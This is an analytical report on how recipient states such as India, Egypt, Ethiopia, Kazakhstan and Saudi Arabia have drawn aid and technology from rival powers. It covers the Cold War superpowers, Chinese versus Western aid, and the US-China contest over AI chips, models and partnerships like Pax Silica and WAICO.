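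India asked the United States to finance its next steel mill, at Bokaro. The plan called for a loan of $512 million and a later one of $379 million, which would have made it the largest American aid project anywhere, according to Time's *Foreign Aid*. President Kennedy supported it. The CIA warned in *Soviet Capabilities to Support Expansion of India's Steel Industry* that India would probably turn to Moscow if the United States refused. But a committee on foreign aid under General Lucius Clay objected to financing such state enterprises, and all three existing mills had far exceeded their budgets, according to the second page of the Time article.

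In August 1963 Congress added a clause to its foreign aid bill that would have excluded the Bokaro steel plant from aid for a year. India's steel minister, C. Subramaniam, told parliament on 11 September that India had withdrawn its request for aid to save time and spare both governments further embarrassment. Members asked whether the Soviet ambassador had promised help. Subramaniam replied that no country had made a specific offer (Lok Sabha 1963).

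The Soviet agreement followed sixteen months later, on 25 January 1965. It provided up to 190 million roubles, in twelve instalments at 2.5% interest, for a plant able to produce 1.5 to 2.9 million tonnes a year (Lok Sabha 1965). At the official exchange rate, that was about $211 million, less than half the first American loan under discussion. India had hoped eventually to produce four million tonnes a year at Bokaro.

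| Project | Lender | Date | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aswan Dam | United States, Britain and World Bank | Planned December 1955, withdrawn July 1956 | About $400 million | Half grants, half loan |
| Aswan, first stage | Soviet Union | December 1958 | About $100 million | 12 instalments, 2.5% |
| Aswan, second stage | Soviet Union | 1960 | $216 million | Same as first stage |
| Bokaro | United States | Requested, withdrawn September 1963 | $512 million, then $379 million | Loans; Congress never approved them |
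| Bokaro | Soviet Union | January 1965 | About $211 million | 12 instalments, 2.5% |

Moscow charged Egypt and India the same interest rate, so both apparently used the rivalry to get projects financed rather than to get cheaper loans. Bokaro also shows how hard it is to use one power's interest to influence the other when the other's government is divided. Kennedy worried about losing India to the Soviets, but the legislators who controlled the money had other concerns, including the use of American taxes to build state-owned industry.

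### Factions, fighter jets and food

India did not bargain as a single actor. Engerman's central argument is that groups inside recipient countries "used the Cold War as a development weapon" against their domestic opponents. P. C. Mahalanobis, a physicist and statistician who largely shaped India's second five-year plan, invited leading economists from both blocs to his institute in Calcutta, and their visits strengthened his standing at home. Homi Bhabha, head of the atomic energy programme, hosted American and Soviet delegations at the same time in February 1960. His direct contacts with Washington and Moscow let him bypass the Planning Commission and the cabinet.

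This bargaining worked for Mahalanobis and Bhabha, but India may have gained less. A reviewer in ThePrint asks whether a united India could have got more from both sides while giving up less control over its policies. Engerman argues that competition for aid weakened Indian institutions, and he points to growth that averaged only 0.3% per person a year from 1961 to 1966.

Other historians find this part of the book less convincing. In the discussion by Raghavan and colleagues, Manu Bhagavan notes that the book compares India's growth with South Korea's 8.7% without explaining the gap, and Tanvi Madan thinks it may exaggerate how much foreign aid shaped India's economic policies. Andreas Hilger doubts that the alliances between Indian factions and foreign donors caused the institutional decline of the 1970s. Settling the matter would require an estimate of how India would have fared with less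 aid, or with only one donor.

Relying on a supplier with other interests could be dangerous. In 1962 India bought Soviet MiG-21 fighters, which its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, hoped would deter a Chinese attack. After China complained to Moscow, Khrushchev delayed the delivery and told China but not India. War between India and China broke out in October. Bhagavan's summary suggests that the delay effectively cleared the way for the Chinese offensive.

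The United States attached more conditions to its aid. Early in the 1960s India had asked for money it could spend on imports of its choice. By the middle of the decade the United States was linking aid to family planning, farm policy and less Indian criticism of the Vietnam War. When harvests failed, President Lyndon Johnson kept India on what officials called a "short tether", approving grain in small shipments so that he could withhold the next one. India promised to devalue its currency in exchange for food aid. *Forging the Indian Steel Industry* calls this a humiliation for leaders who had expected independence to end famine.

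Soviet friendship did not protect India from this pressure, probably because Moscow could finance a steel mill but had no comparable surplus of grain. It had already refused an Indian request for grain in 1946. A threat to turn to the other power works only for goods that the other power can supply, so a country may have a strong alternative in one negotiation and none in the next. India still did not yield on everything. Latham, a historian of American development policy, writes that Nehru, Nasser and Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah all kept criticising American interventions and resisted concessions that would limit their sovereignty. Nehru had died by the time of the food crisis, but his successors continued to criticise the war in Vietnam.

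### Ethiopia and Somalia change patrons

In the Horn of Africa, the superpowers exchanged clients. The United States had long supported the Ethiopian empire, and the Soviet Union armed neighbouring Somalia. A communist government took power in Ethiopia after the 1974 revolution. When Somalia invaded in 1977 to seize the Ogaden region, the Soviet Union sided with Ethiopia. Somalia expelled its Soviet advisers and turned to the United States.

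Broich (2017), in *U.S. and Soviet foreign aid during the Cold War*, calls the two countries "classic examples of pawns". He also finds that Ethiopia's imperial and communist governments both tried to get as much foreign money as possible while giving up as little control over policy as they could. These findings are compatible because a small state can bargain hard over each agreement and still have no say in whether its patron finds a more attractive partner in a neighboring country.

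Switching sides is also a different strategy from playing the superpowers against each other. Egypt and India dealt with both powers at once for years, while Ethiopia had one main supplier before its switch and another after it. Broich argues that heavy dependence on a single ally played a decisive part in the fall of both governments. After a state switches sides during a war, a threat to switch back is hard to believe because its army needs the new patron's ammunition.

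### What the donors got for their money

Case studies tend to focus on dramatic deals, so Meyer and Wesseler assembled data on all non-aligned countries from 1955 to 1985 to find out what aid usually bought. For Soviet aid, they digitised declassified CIA reports that tracked around 4,000 communist aid projects, including arms deliveries. For American aid, they used the US government's record of overseas loans and grants. Both sources list commitments rather than payments. Because Soviet deals usually covered several years, they spread each one over five.

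A statistical model turns each country's votes in the UN General Assembly into a position on a scale from 0 (Soviet) to 1 (American). The results match known events. Chile's score, for example, dropped after the country elected the socialist Salvador Allende in 1970 and recovered after the coup against him.

Comparing aid with votes directly would be misleading, because donors may send the most money to countries that are already drifting away from them. Aid would then look useless even if it had slowed the drift. Meyer and Wesseler therefore look for changes in aid that had nothing to do with the recipient. They multiply a country's share of a superpower's past aid to its region by that superpower's aid to the rest of the region in a given year. If a country had received a tenth of past American aid to Latin America, and the United States then gave the rest of the region an extra $100 million,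 the country's predicted aid would rise by $10 million, whatever its government had done.

The method works only if regional aid budgets follow politics in Washington and Moscow rather than a trend that also affects how recipients vote. Meyer and Wesseler check this by testing whether a region's voting predicts the aid it receives, and find that it does not. They also study Jimmy Carter's cuts to military aid for Latin America, which exceeded 75%. Countries that had depended more on this aid moved away from the United States afterwards.

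Aid shifted countries' votes only slightly. Doubling a superpower's aid to a country moved that country towards it by about 2.5% of a standard deviation. For the United States, this was about 1% of the distance between a neutral country and the average NATO member. Starting from the average level of aid, moving a country from 0.50 to 0.51 on the voting scale would cost an extra $120 million, and moving it to 0.55 would cost more than $2.5 billion. The effect faded about three years after the aid commitment. The American estimate has considerable statistical uncertainty, but even an effect several times larger would be modest.

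This suggests that recipients did well if they were trading votes for aid, since they collected over 2% of GDP a year and hardly changed their positions. Many large recipients of Soviet aid voted in 1980 to condemn the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and many recipients of American aid had voted in 1975 for a resolution that called Zionism a form of racism. But donors might also have wanted things other than votes, such as a naval base, and some aid may simply have stopped a country from moving towards the rival superpower. Meyer and Wesseler think the Aswan loans had that effect. They attribute only about 2% of Egypt's shift towards the Soviet Union in the late 1950s to the dam, and Egypt's position changed little after 1960.

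Meyer and Wesseler also estimate that aid gave the United States net benefits worth about five times its cost. This estimate deserves less weight than the others because they infer how much Washington valued alignment from how much it spent, assuming it spent wisely. If Washington overpaid, they would be counting the waste as evidence of high value.

The United States tried to enforce a stricter bargain in 1986, when Congress authorised the president to restrict aid to countries that routinely opposed American positions at the UN. Devpolicy's *All (geo)politics is local* (2024) reports that Charles Kegley and Steven Hook found no association between aid and UN votes, either before the law or in the three years after it. Some recipients sided with Washington less often after the law. Kegley and Hook suggest that many governments thought the aid was not worth deferring to Washington for, and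 note that American agencies applied the policy inconsistently.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Meyer and Wesseler, who did find an effect. Three years of votes could easily fail to reveal an influence as weak as the one they estimate over three decades. Both results imply that a recipient could keep most of its independence at the UN without losing much aid.

As Meyer and Wesseler's model predicts, aid went disproportionately to countries where both superpowers had some economic influence. Total aid over five-year periods was highest where neither superpower dominated and fell as one gained a large lead. This pattern appears in all four versions of the analysis, though one is too imprecise to provide much evidence. Mexico, which depended heavily on trade with the United States, received little American aid, as did Mali, which traded mostly with the Soviets. Egypt and Jordan, where both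 superpowers had substantial economic influence, were among the largest recipients, but most poor countries could not expect to receive as much as Egypt by copying its policy.

### When the rivalry eased

Egypt and India were best able to play the superpowers against each other from roughly 1955 to 1965. The political scientist George Liska, in Liska and Meier's *Foreign Aid*, puts the peak of the aid race in the late 1950s. He thought the superpowers were then slowly reaching a tacit understanding on limits to the race, because both had found that aid gave them less control than they expected.

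Debt also reduced what recipients gained. In 1967 Egypt drew $88 million in Soviet economic aid and repaid $21 million. By 1970 it was repaying $65 million and drawing only $45 million. At the end of 1971 it owed almost $1.5 billion for economic and military aid. The CIA concluded in July 1972 that Egypt could manage without Soviet economic aid, but that losing Soviet trade would hurt it badly, because the Soviet Union bought nearly 40% of Egypt's cotton crop. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Libya had become Egypt's main sources of official finance after the 1967 war with Israel, and Libya's leader had reportedly offered it another $600–700 million.

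Egypt made a second, more lucrative bargain at Camp David in 1978, when it agreed to make peace with Israel. American aid then rose more than fivefold. Meyer and Wesseler estimate that the money accounts for about a tenth of Egypt's shift towards the United States in UN votes. The rest presumably came from decisions that its president, Anwar Sadat, had made for other reasons, although the aid now rewarded those too.

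Détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s, did not reliably reduce the aid they gave other states. American aid to Asia fell after the Vietnam War, and total American aid shrank as a share of GDP throughout the Cold War, to less than 0.2% by 1990. But Soviet aid expanded greatly in the mid-1970s, much of it as weapons. Soviet strategists believed that matching the United States in nuclear arms had earned their country an equal right to intervene in other regions. The superpowers could agree to limit the risk of nuclear war while still competing for clients, and the United States and China might likewise keep competing for them even if they agree to limit the risks of AI.

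The end of the Cold War had a clearer effect on aid. Mikhail Gorbachev largely withdrew the Soviet Union from the competition in the second half of the 1980s, and the country dissolved in 1991. Western aid fell during the 1990s. Pressure on donors' budgets may have contributed, but the timing suggests that part of the aid had been a response to the Soviet threat, and that poor countries lost that part when the threat ended.

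## Whether Chinese money has improved the terms of Western aid

In the 2000s poor countries gained another alternative to Western money. Chinese aid commitments grew by about 11% a year between 2000 and 2019, while American commitments grew by about 5%. Meyer and Wesseler estimate that by 2015–19 China was giving about half as much aid as the United States in grants and cheap loans, and about three times as much if its more commercial lending is included. If recipients benefit from rivalry, Western donors should have responded by giving them more aid or offering better terms. China does not publish full figures, so most research relies on AidData, which reconstructs Chinese commitments largely from public reports.

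### American aid follows Chinese aid, within limits

In *Contesting Influence* (2026), Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro studied American and Chinese aid commitments to 144 countries from 2000 to 2019. After adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, they found that American aid to a country stays about the same when Chinese aid to it rises. But this comparison could hide a real effect if, for instance, China gives more where the United States is already cutting aid. Like Meyer and Wesseler, they therefore looked for changes in aid that were unrelated to the recipient.

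Researchers have used changes in Chinese heavy industry to test whether Chinese aid affects American aid. China often makes more steel, cement, glass, iron and aluminium than it needs, and uses some of the surplus in building projects abroad. After a year of unusually high output, it therefore has more projects to offer. Few go to countries that recognise the government of Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. A glut of steel should thus raise Chinese aid to a country that never recognised Taiwan during the period studied, but hardly affect aid to one that always did. If American aid also rises more in the first country, Chinese aid is the likely cause.

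By this method, 1% more Chinese aid leads to about 0.3% more American aid (0.33% in the paper's text, 0.30% in its main estimate). If China gives a country $100 million a year and the United States gives it $200 million, another $10 million from China would lead to about $6 million more from the United States. The true effect of a 1% rise in Chinese aid could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6%.

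Caiazzo and colleagues concede that their estimate mainly describes countries where recognition of Taiwan was in dispute, and that China and the United States may sometimes have responded to the same needs. One of their checks also raises a doubt about the estimate. In the fourteen countries that stopped recognizing Taiwan during the period, Chinese aid rose in the years before the switch while American aid stayed flat. Caiazzo and colleagues take this to suggest that recognition of Taiwan has no effect of its own on American aid. But if American aid follows Chinese aid, it should have risen in these countries too, though fourteen are too few to settle the matter.

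The American response is about a quarter stronger in countries that host an unusually large share of the US troops in their region. It is also stronger in major markets for American exports and in countries that vote with Washington at the UN. The United States seems to spend more on keeping its friends than on winning over China's, so a country gains most from Chinese attention when Washington already values it as a partner. Caiazzo and colleagues found no link between US-China tension and the American response over the whole period, and only a weak one after Xi Jinping took power in late 2012.

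Two studies seem to disagree about how Western governments respond to Chinese aid. Humphrey and Michaelowa (2019) found that the World Bank and, more strongly, the African Development Bank committed more infrastructure finance to countries that China favoured, while individual Western governments did not. Röthel (2025) examined aid projects in 157 countries and found that four Western governments, especially the United States and Germany, were more likely to give aid to regions where China had already worked. Both could be right, since a government can move its projects closer to China's without giving the country more money.

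### Fewer conditions on World Bank loans

More money does not necessarily mean better terms. World Bank loans often carry conditions, such as privatising state companies or cutting the budget deficit. When a country also borrows from China, the Bank could add conditions to keep it from taking on too much debt, or drop some to keep it as a customer.

*Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez 2017) found that World Bank loans to 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 carried 15% fewer conditions for every "percentage-point increase" in Chinese aid. That unit is probably a mistake, because the working version (Hernandez 2015) gives 16% fewer conditions for each one-unit increase in the natural log of Chinese aid, which means aid 2.7 times as large. On the 2015 measure, doubling Chinese aid would remove about two conditions from a loan that had 20.

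Hernandez's result disappears under one choice of control variables. It also depends on a count of loan conditions in which a minor reporting duty counts as much as the sale of a national railway. The average number of conditions per loan fell across Africa after 2007, from 20 or more in most years to 7.6 in 2013, while Chinese lending was growing. Hernandez's method removes changes common to all countries, so it cannot show whether China contributed to that fall.

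Richer borrowers seem to have gained most. Among middle-income African countries, those that received above-average sums from China, India and three Gulf states had 14.6 conditions per World Bank project, and the rest had 24.1. Among low-income countries the gap was less than one condition. These are simple averages, but they fit the idea that a richer country can more easily turn down a loan. Aid from Western governments rarely affected the Bank's conditions, and when it did, the number of conditions rose. Those governments are among the Bank's most influential shareholders, so a French loan gives a borrower much less leverage over the Bank than a Chinese one.

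Later work is divided. In *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, Maroof separated binding conditions from progress markers and also concluded that China was challenging how the Bank provides aid to Africa. Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan found no effect of Chinese aid on how strict the conditions were.

A borrower gains little from fewer conditions if it could have ignored them anyway. Hernandez cites Svensson's study of about 200 World Bank programmes, which found that the Bank's payments did not depend on whether the country had carried out its reforms. Caiazzo and colleagues cite Watkins (2022), who found that African recipients of Chinese assistance complied less with the Bank's project conditions. Some countries may therefore have used Chinese money to avoid meeting conditions they had already accepted.

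Two African cases suggest that China could replace a Western loan but could not cancel debts owed to other lenders. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank wanted market reforms, more openness about public money and an end to short-term borrowing against oil. China offered a $2 billion loan secured on oil, repayable over 17 years, and Angola took it instead. In 2008, the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion exchange of minerals for infrastructure with China. The country would have lost large-scale debt relief from the West if it had signed that deal, so the government reduced the package to $6.2 billion and dropped a clause pledging mining assets as security.

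### More infrastructure, with a corrected result

Chinese finance concentrates on roads, dams and power stations, which many recipients want. In *Emulate or differentiate?*, Zeitz (2021) asked whether the World Bank would imitate this or specialise in areas such as health or better government. Using data on more than 100 countries, she reported that the Bank devoted a larger share of its projects to infrastructure in countries where China spent more.

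She later found an error in her data. A World Bank project can belong to several sectors, and she had treated the first one listed as the largest, although the list was roughly alphabetical. "Government and civil society" comes before "transport", so a road project with a small component for training officials counted as a governance project. The published result no longer holds once the error is corrected.

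The finding does hold for infrastructure projects with no governance component, which made up 14% of World Bank projects and 27% of Chinese ones between 2000 and 2014. Zeitz argues that this narrower definition suits her question better, since Chinese projects have no such component. That is reasonable, but she adopted it after the original measure had failed, which weakens the evidence. If the finding is right, it concerns the terms of aid as well as the sectors it funds, because a government that gets a road without a plan to reform its ministries has escaped some outside supervision.

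### Whether African governments gained bargaining power

Most Western aid negotiators in one survey did not report losing bargaining power because of Chinese competition. Swedlund (2017), in *Is China eroding the bargaining power of traditional donors in Africa?*, surveyed senior officials of Western governments' aid agencies and international lenders in 15 African countries. Of the 49 who answered her main question, 20% said that possible Chinese money reduced their agency's bargaining power, 47% said it did not and 33% were unsure. Their answers hardly varied with how much China had given the country where they worked.

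Negotiators may not like to admit weakness, even anonymously, or may not notice decisions that headquarters makes in response to China. Swedlund therefore also asked them to rate how much their agencies considered China, on a scale from 0 to 10. For future aid allocations, negotiators from international lenders gave an average of 5.0, and those from individual governments 2.3. This resembles Humphrey and Michaelowa's finding that development banks responded to China and Western governments did not.

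Swedlund attributes the survey results partly to the amounts of aid involved. In two of the three countries she studied closely, Western donors and the international lenders gave more than twenty times as much as China.

| Country | Chinese aid, 2000–2011 (% of national income) | Traditional donors' aid, 2000–2011 (% of national income) | Traditional aid relative to government spending, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
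| Ghana | 5.3 | 9.0 | 26% |
| Tanzania | 0.4 | 11.4 | 44% |
| Uganda | 0.6 | 13.1 | 50% |

The largest share of Western aid went to social services such as schools and clinics, while Chinese money paid for infrastructure, usually built by Chinese state companies. A health minister therefore could not credibly threaten to replace a Western vaccination programme with a Chinese dam.

China and Western donors did compete on large construction projects, where Swedlund found that many governments preferred China, mainly for its speed. Senegal's former president Abdoulaye Wade wrote that a contract that took five years to settle with the World Bank took three months with the Chinese. But Chinese loans could be more expensive. Ghana signed a $3 billion loan with the China Development Bank in 2011 that turned out to carry commercial interest rates, and it reportedly cancelled half.

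Swedlund also warns against crediting China with a wider change. Chinese firms favour growing economies, which need less aid anyway. In Ghana, aid fell from 12.4% of national income in 2000 to 2.9% in 2013 as foreign investment rose. Donors there worried more about oil revenue than about China.

The survey and the statistical studies measure different things, because Washington can respond to China, as it did to Moscow, even if the recipient's negotiators ask for nothing. None of these studies documents a government using a Chinese offer to demand better terms from a Western donor. They suggest that some recipients got more money and fewer conditions, but do not show how much of this the recipients brought about themselves.

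### What happens when one rival stops paying

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID), the main American aid agency, suspended its programmes on 20 January 2025 and closed on 1 July, according to Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026). Many people expected China to take its place, including Democrats in the US Senate, who argued this in a report described in Devex's *Are US aid cuts a perfect opening for China?*

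Meyer and Wesseler reach a different conclusion using a model based on aid, trade and UN votes in 2015–19. They simulate cutting American aid to five cents per person in every country, then let China choose how much to pay. They hold constant each country's own preferences and the value China places on that country's alignment.

As in the Cold War version, the payment is proportional to a(1 − a), but alignment, a, now runs from 0 for China to 1 for the United States. Without American aid, the average country moves about 0.035 towards China. Applying that shift to four imaginary countries shows why China's response varies.

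| Alignment before the shutdown | Alignment after | Change in Chinese aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.765 | +12% |
| 0.60 | 0.565 | +2% |
| 0.40 | 0.365 | −3% |
| 0.20 | 0.165 | −14% |

Most developing countries already leaned towards China, so the shutdown makes their support more secure and gives Beijing less reason to pay for it. Chinese aid falls by 5–10% in much of Africa. Burundi had been receiving aid worth about 2% of its GDP from the United States and 0.8% from China. It loses nearly all of the American aid, and the Chinese aid falls to 0.7% of GDP. Chinese aid rises in a few countries that leaned towards Washington, such as Albania, Colombia and Liberia, because China now has a better chance of winning them over.

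The prediction that China would not fill the gap holds under several changes to the assumptions, including counting China's commercial loans. But the model relies on Cold War estimates of how aid affects UN votes and assumes that China gives aid only to gain alignment.

So far the evidence fits the model's general prediction better than its exact one. Sun, in *Trump 2.0*, reports that China's 2026 budget, its first since the shutdown, raised bilateral aid only marginally. Its aid agency received 3% more for foreign assistance, while China's contributions through multilateral bodies fell. The Economist's *The gutting of USAID has left a void China will not fill* (2026) reached the same conclusion. Bilateral aid did still rise, however, and the agency's assistance budget is only about $10 million because most Chinese finance passes through state banks. The Lowy Institute reports that China's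 project commitments have rebounded since the pandemic depressed them in 2020–22.

China might also have held back regardless of what Washington did. Pearls and Irritations' *Trump's USAID cuts only accelerate the West's miserly convergence with China* notes that China had slashed its own international lending. China also did not specialise in the work USAID left behind. According to a summary in Shinn (2025), *Will China Replace US Foreign Aid?*, *Into the Breach* (Custer, Burgess and Sritharan, 2025) considered China unlikely to replace American health, governance and humanitarian work. Comparing countries would be a sharper test, because the model predicts that Chinese aid will fall in Burundi and rise in Liberia. Meyer and Wesseler cite press reports from Liberia that match this prediction, but evidence from one country is limited.

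China's recent dealings with Europe offer some support for the reasoning behind the model. The Trump administration's quarrels with its allies gave Beijing a chance to court them, and European leaders travelled there for a summit in July 2025. According to Sun, Beijing concluded that Europe was losing American support and so had a weaker bargaining position, and saw no need to make large concessions. It offered modest cooperation on climate and rare-earth exports, and left most of Europe's trade complaints unanswered.

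## What states have obtained from competing US and Chinese AI offers

The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, but both it and China have been competing harder for AI customers and partners. American companies sell the best chips and run the most capable models, while Chinese companies sell cheaper equipment and publish strong models that anyone can download. Many governments have accepted offers from both countries, but cases in which one power's offer led the other to improve its own are much harder to document.

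### American chips, and permission to buy them

In mid-2025 only the United States could export advanced AI chips in large numbers, according to *The Other AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Lu and Winter-Levy 2025). Export controls had denied Chinese firms the best chipmaking tools, and those firms could not meet demand even at home. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also accounted for 59% of the world's capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities that rent out computing power. The best American models are mostly offered over the internet. Customers of these services never hold the models' parameters and need the supplier's continuing permission to use them. The suspension of American models in June 2026 showed the risk of this dependence.

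Little of this is aid. Third states buy the chips, or private companies invest hoping to profit, and Washington mainly contributes an export licence. During the Cold War, American aid commitments to non-aligned states averaged almost $14 billion a year in 2011 dollars. In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million for Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent.

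The headline value of an AI deal is a poor guide to how much a state has gained. A $1 billion grant makes the recipient $1 billion richer, but a licence to buy $1 billion of chips is worth only the extra profit the buyer makes by using those chips instead of the next-best supplier's.

In return, Washington wants to keep the chips out of Chinese hands. Lu and Winter-Levy recommend asking large developing countries to commit to aligning with American export controls, meeting security standards in data centres, and removing Chinese networking hardware from sensitive systems. Washington also wants market share. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, described the goal as making American-led systems "the global default".

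### Chinese models, equipment and finance

Chinese suppliers compete mainly on price. In Southeast Asia, their cloud services typically cost 20–40% less than American ones, according to Lu and Winter-Levy. China's state banks help finance data centres and telecommunications networks, and they seldom demand economic or political reforms, though they may have unstated expectations about the borrower's foreign policy. Chinese developers also advertise support for more languages. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly handle 119 languages and dialects, while Llama 4, from the American company Meta, covers twelve. Lu and Winter-Levy aren't sure the Chinese models are that much better at languages, but the claim shows where Alibaba is looking for customers.

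Chinese models have become a serious alternative to American ones. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, rivals leading American systems on several benchmarks, according to *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026). CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese share of use on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for models, rose from less than 15% to more than 54% in a year. That figure probably overstates China's share of all AI use, because developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily and often look for the cheapest.

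Open-weight models are hard to use as leverage. A power can withhold a loan or a chip from a country that disappoints it, but anyone can download published weights. The models earn Beijing goodwill and bring Chinese companies business in related equipment and services, but Beijing can't easily ask a government for anything in exchange for a model it already has.

Chinese finance is easier to direct at particular countries. AidData has found Chinese government grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. The largest recipients include Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya, according to Chan and Tang's Associated Press report, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

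The AidData figure counts countries rather than money, and "enable" could cover much ordinary digital infrastructure. The figure shows how widely China has spread its support, but not whether recipients bargained for it or whether Washington responded. Caiazzo and colleagues found that American aid in general follows Chinese aid, but nobody has yet tested whether the same is true of support for AI projects.

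### Two organisations with few obligations

Both powers have also set up bodies for other countries to join. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with six partners: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. They signed a declaration on securing supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other AI inputs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission had signed for the European Union in June. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, so the tallies seem to differ only over Taiwan.

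China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, had joined by early August. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first member to ratify, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the membership at 38 at that point. WAICO was still preparing for full operations.

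| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Start | Declaration of December 2025 | Agreement of July 2026 |
| First signatories | 7 | 29 |
| Latest count | 25 (August 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
| Form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation with a council and secretariat |
| Attraction for members | Investment, manufacturing, access to American technology | Training, technical cooperation, a voice in AI rules |
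| What members agree to work on | Secure supply chains, protection of technology | Shared research, industrial projects, open-source AI |

So far the direct benefits of Pax Silica look modest. According to IANS's *AI security* (2026), Helberg's examples in June included a $50 million logistics project for Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. Bureaucracy Times reported that the official listing for the Panama project put its total funding at $0. Members are presumably drawn more by the hope of easier access to American chips and investors.

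WAICO's benefits are still mostly promises, and countries don't seem to need membership to get Chinese help. At least 40 of the 77 countries in AidData's count are outside the organisation. Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh were among the largest recipients, and none was on the August list of members.

Membership also carries few duties. Bean reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. In November 2026 its seven founders, together with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), went somewhat further. Their San Francisco Declaration provides for working groups on supply chains, technology security and other subjects, but leaves open how members will carry out their commitments. Since neither body requires much of its members, a government can join both without giving up much.

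Washington has begun to object to countries working with both sides. The State Department said in the autumn that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while taking a substantial part in rival initiatives, and it has drafted a letter on exclusive membership.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in accepting both offers. In mid-June 2026 its government signed agreements for a "Data Center Valley" in the north-east of the country. Late that month its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement.

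Kazakhstan's data-centre deal is worth up to $10 billion. The country's main partner is Firebird, an American startup backed by Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), in *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird*. *«Долина ЦОДов»* (365info.kz, 2026) reports that an Nvidia vice-president and the American ambassador, Julie Stufft, attended talks with the Kazakh prime minister. The ambassador's presence suggests that Washington supported the project, but not that it paid for any of it.

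Kazakhstan eventually wants one gigawatt of data centre capacity, but the first building should open in June 2027 with 50 megawatts, a twentieth of that, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Data Center Valley*. An earlier plan gave the first centre 125 megawatts. In November the target date for the full gigawatt was 2029, according to Kemelova (2026), *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029*.

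Local officials say Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, though that figure covers the whole economy, not just AI. Xi Jinping met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in July 2026 to expand cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's global infrastructure programme.

The dates make it hard to argue that either country's offer led the other to improve its own. China's record investment came the year before the Firebird agreements, so it cannot have been a response to them. The agreements came a month before Kazakhstan signed up to WAICO, though American officials could still have known that it was likely to join, or worried about Chinese investment in general. But Kazakhstan also had ordinary attractions for a data-centre company, such as cheap electricity, and Washington had separate reasons to be interested in its minerals.

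Kazakhstan's concessions are also hard to identify. It is supplying a site and power, and it has endorsed the principles of two organisations that are supposed to be rivals. It does not seem to have given up anything Chinese to get American investment, or the reverse. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Chan and Tang that "everyone is hedging" and that Kazakhstan did not want a binary choice. This fits Kuik's account of hedging as insurance better than it fits playing off, since Kazakhstan has kept both relationships without obviously trying to get the two powers to outbid each other. Masalimova also called Kazakhstan's position "very precarious". If Washington enforces its view of trusted partners, Kazakhstan may have to choose before most of the data centre is built.

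### Saudi Arabia combines the two

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company that has a deal with Nvidia to expand the kingdom's computing power. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. In September 2026 Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model.

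Humain took American chips and a Chinese model, choosing the supplier that suited it for each. A data centre needs both, and the chips make the model more useful, so the American and Chinese offers were not really competing in this case. The company gained from both countries' industries without having to set them against each other. Humain also needed no agreement with Beijing, because the model was open.

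Saudi Arabia had secured its American chips a year earlier, so the Chinese model cannot have been the reason it got them. The model might affect the next round of licences, but it isn't obvious how. American officials could offer Humain better terms to draw it towards American models, or decide that sending chips to a company working with Chinese technology is riskier.

### The Emirates choose

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, made a clearer trade. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, which worried American officials. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The following April, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, along with a binding security agreement that the companies had developed in consultation with the American and Emirati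 governments. In November 2025 G42 received the same chip authorisation as Humain.

Of the five cases, this comes closest to a state using one power to get something from the other. If G42 had never bought from Huawei, it would have had no Huawei equipment to give up, and Washington might have been less interested in winning it over.

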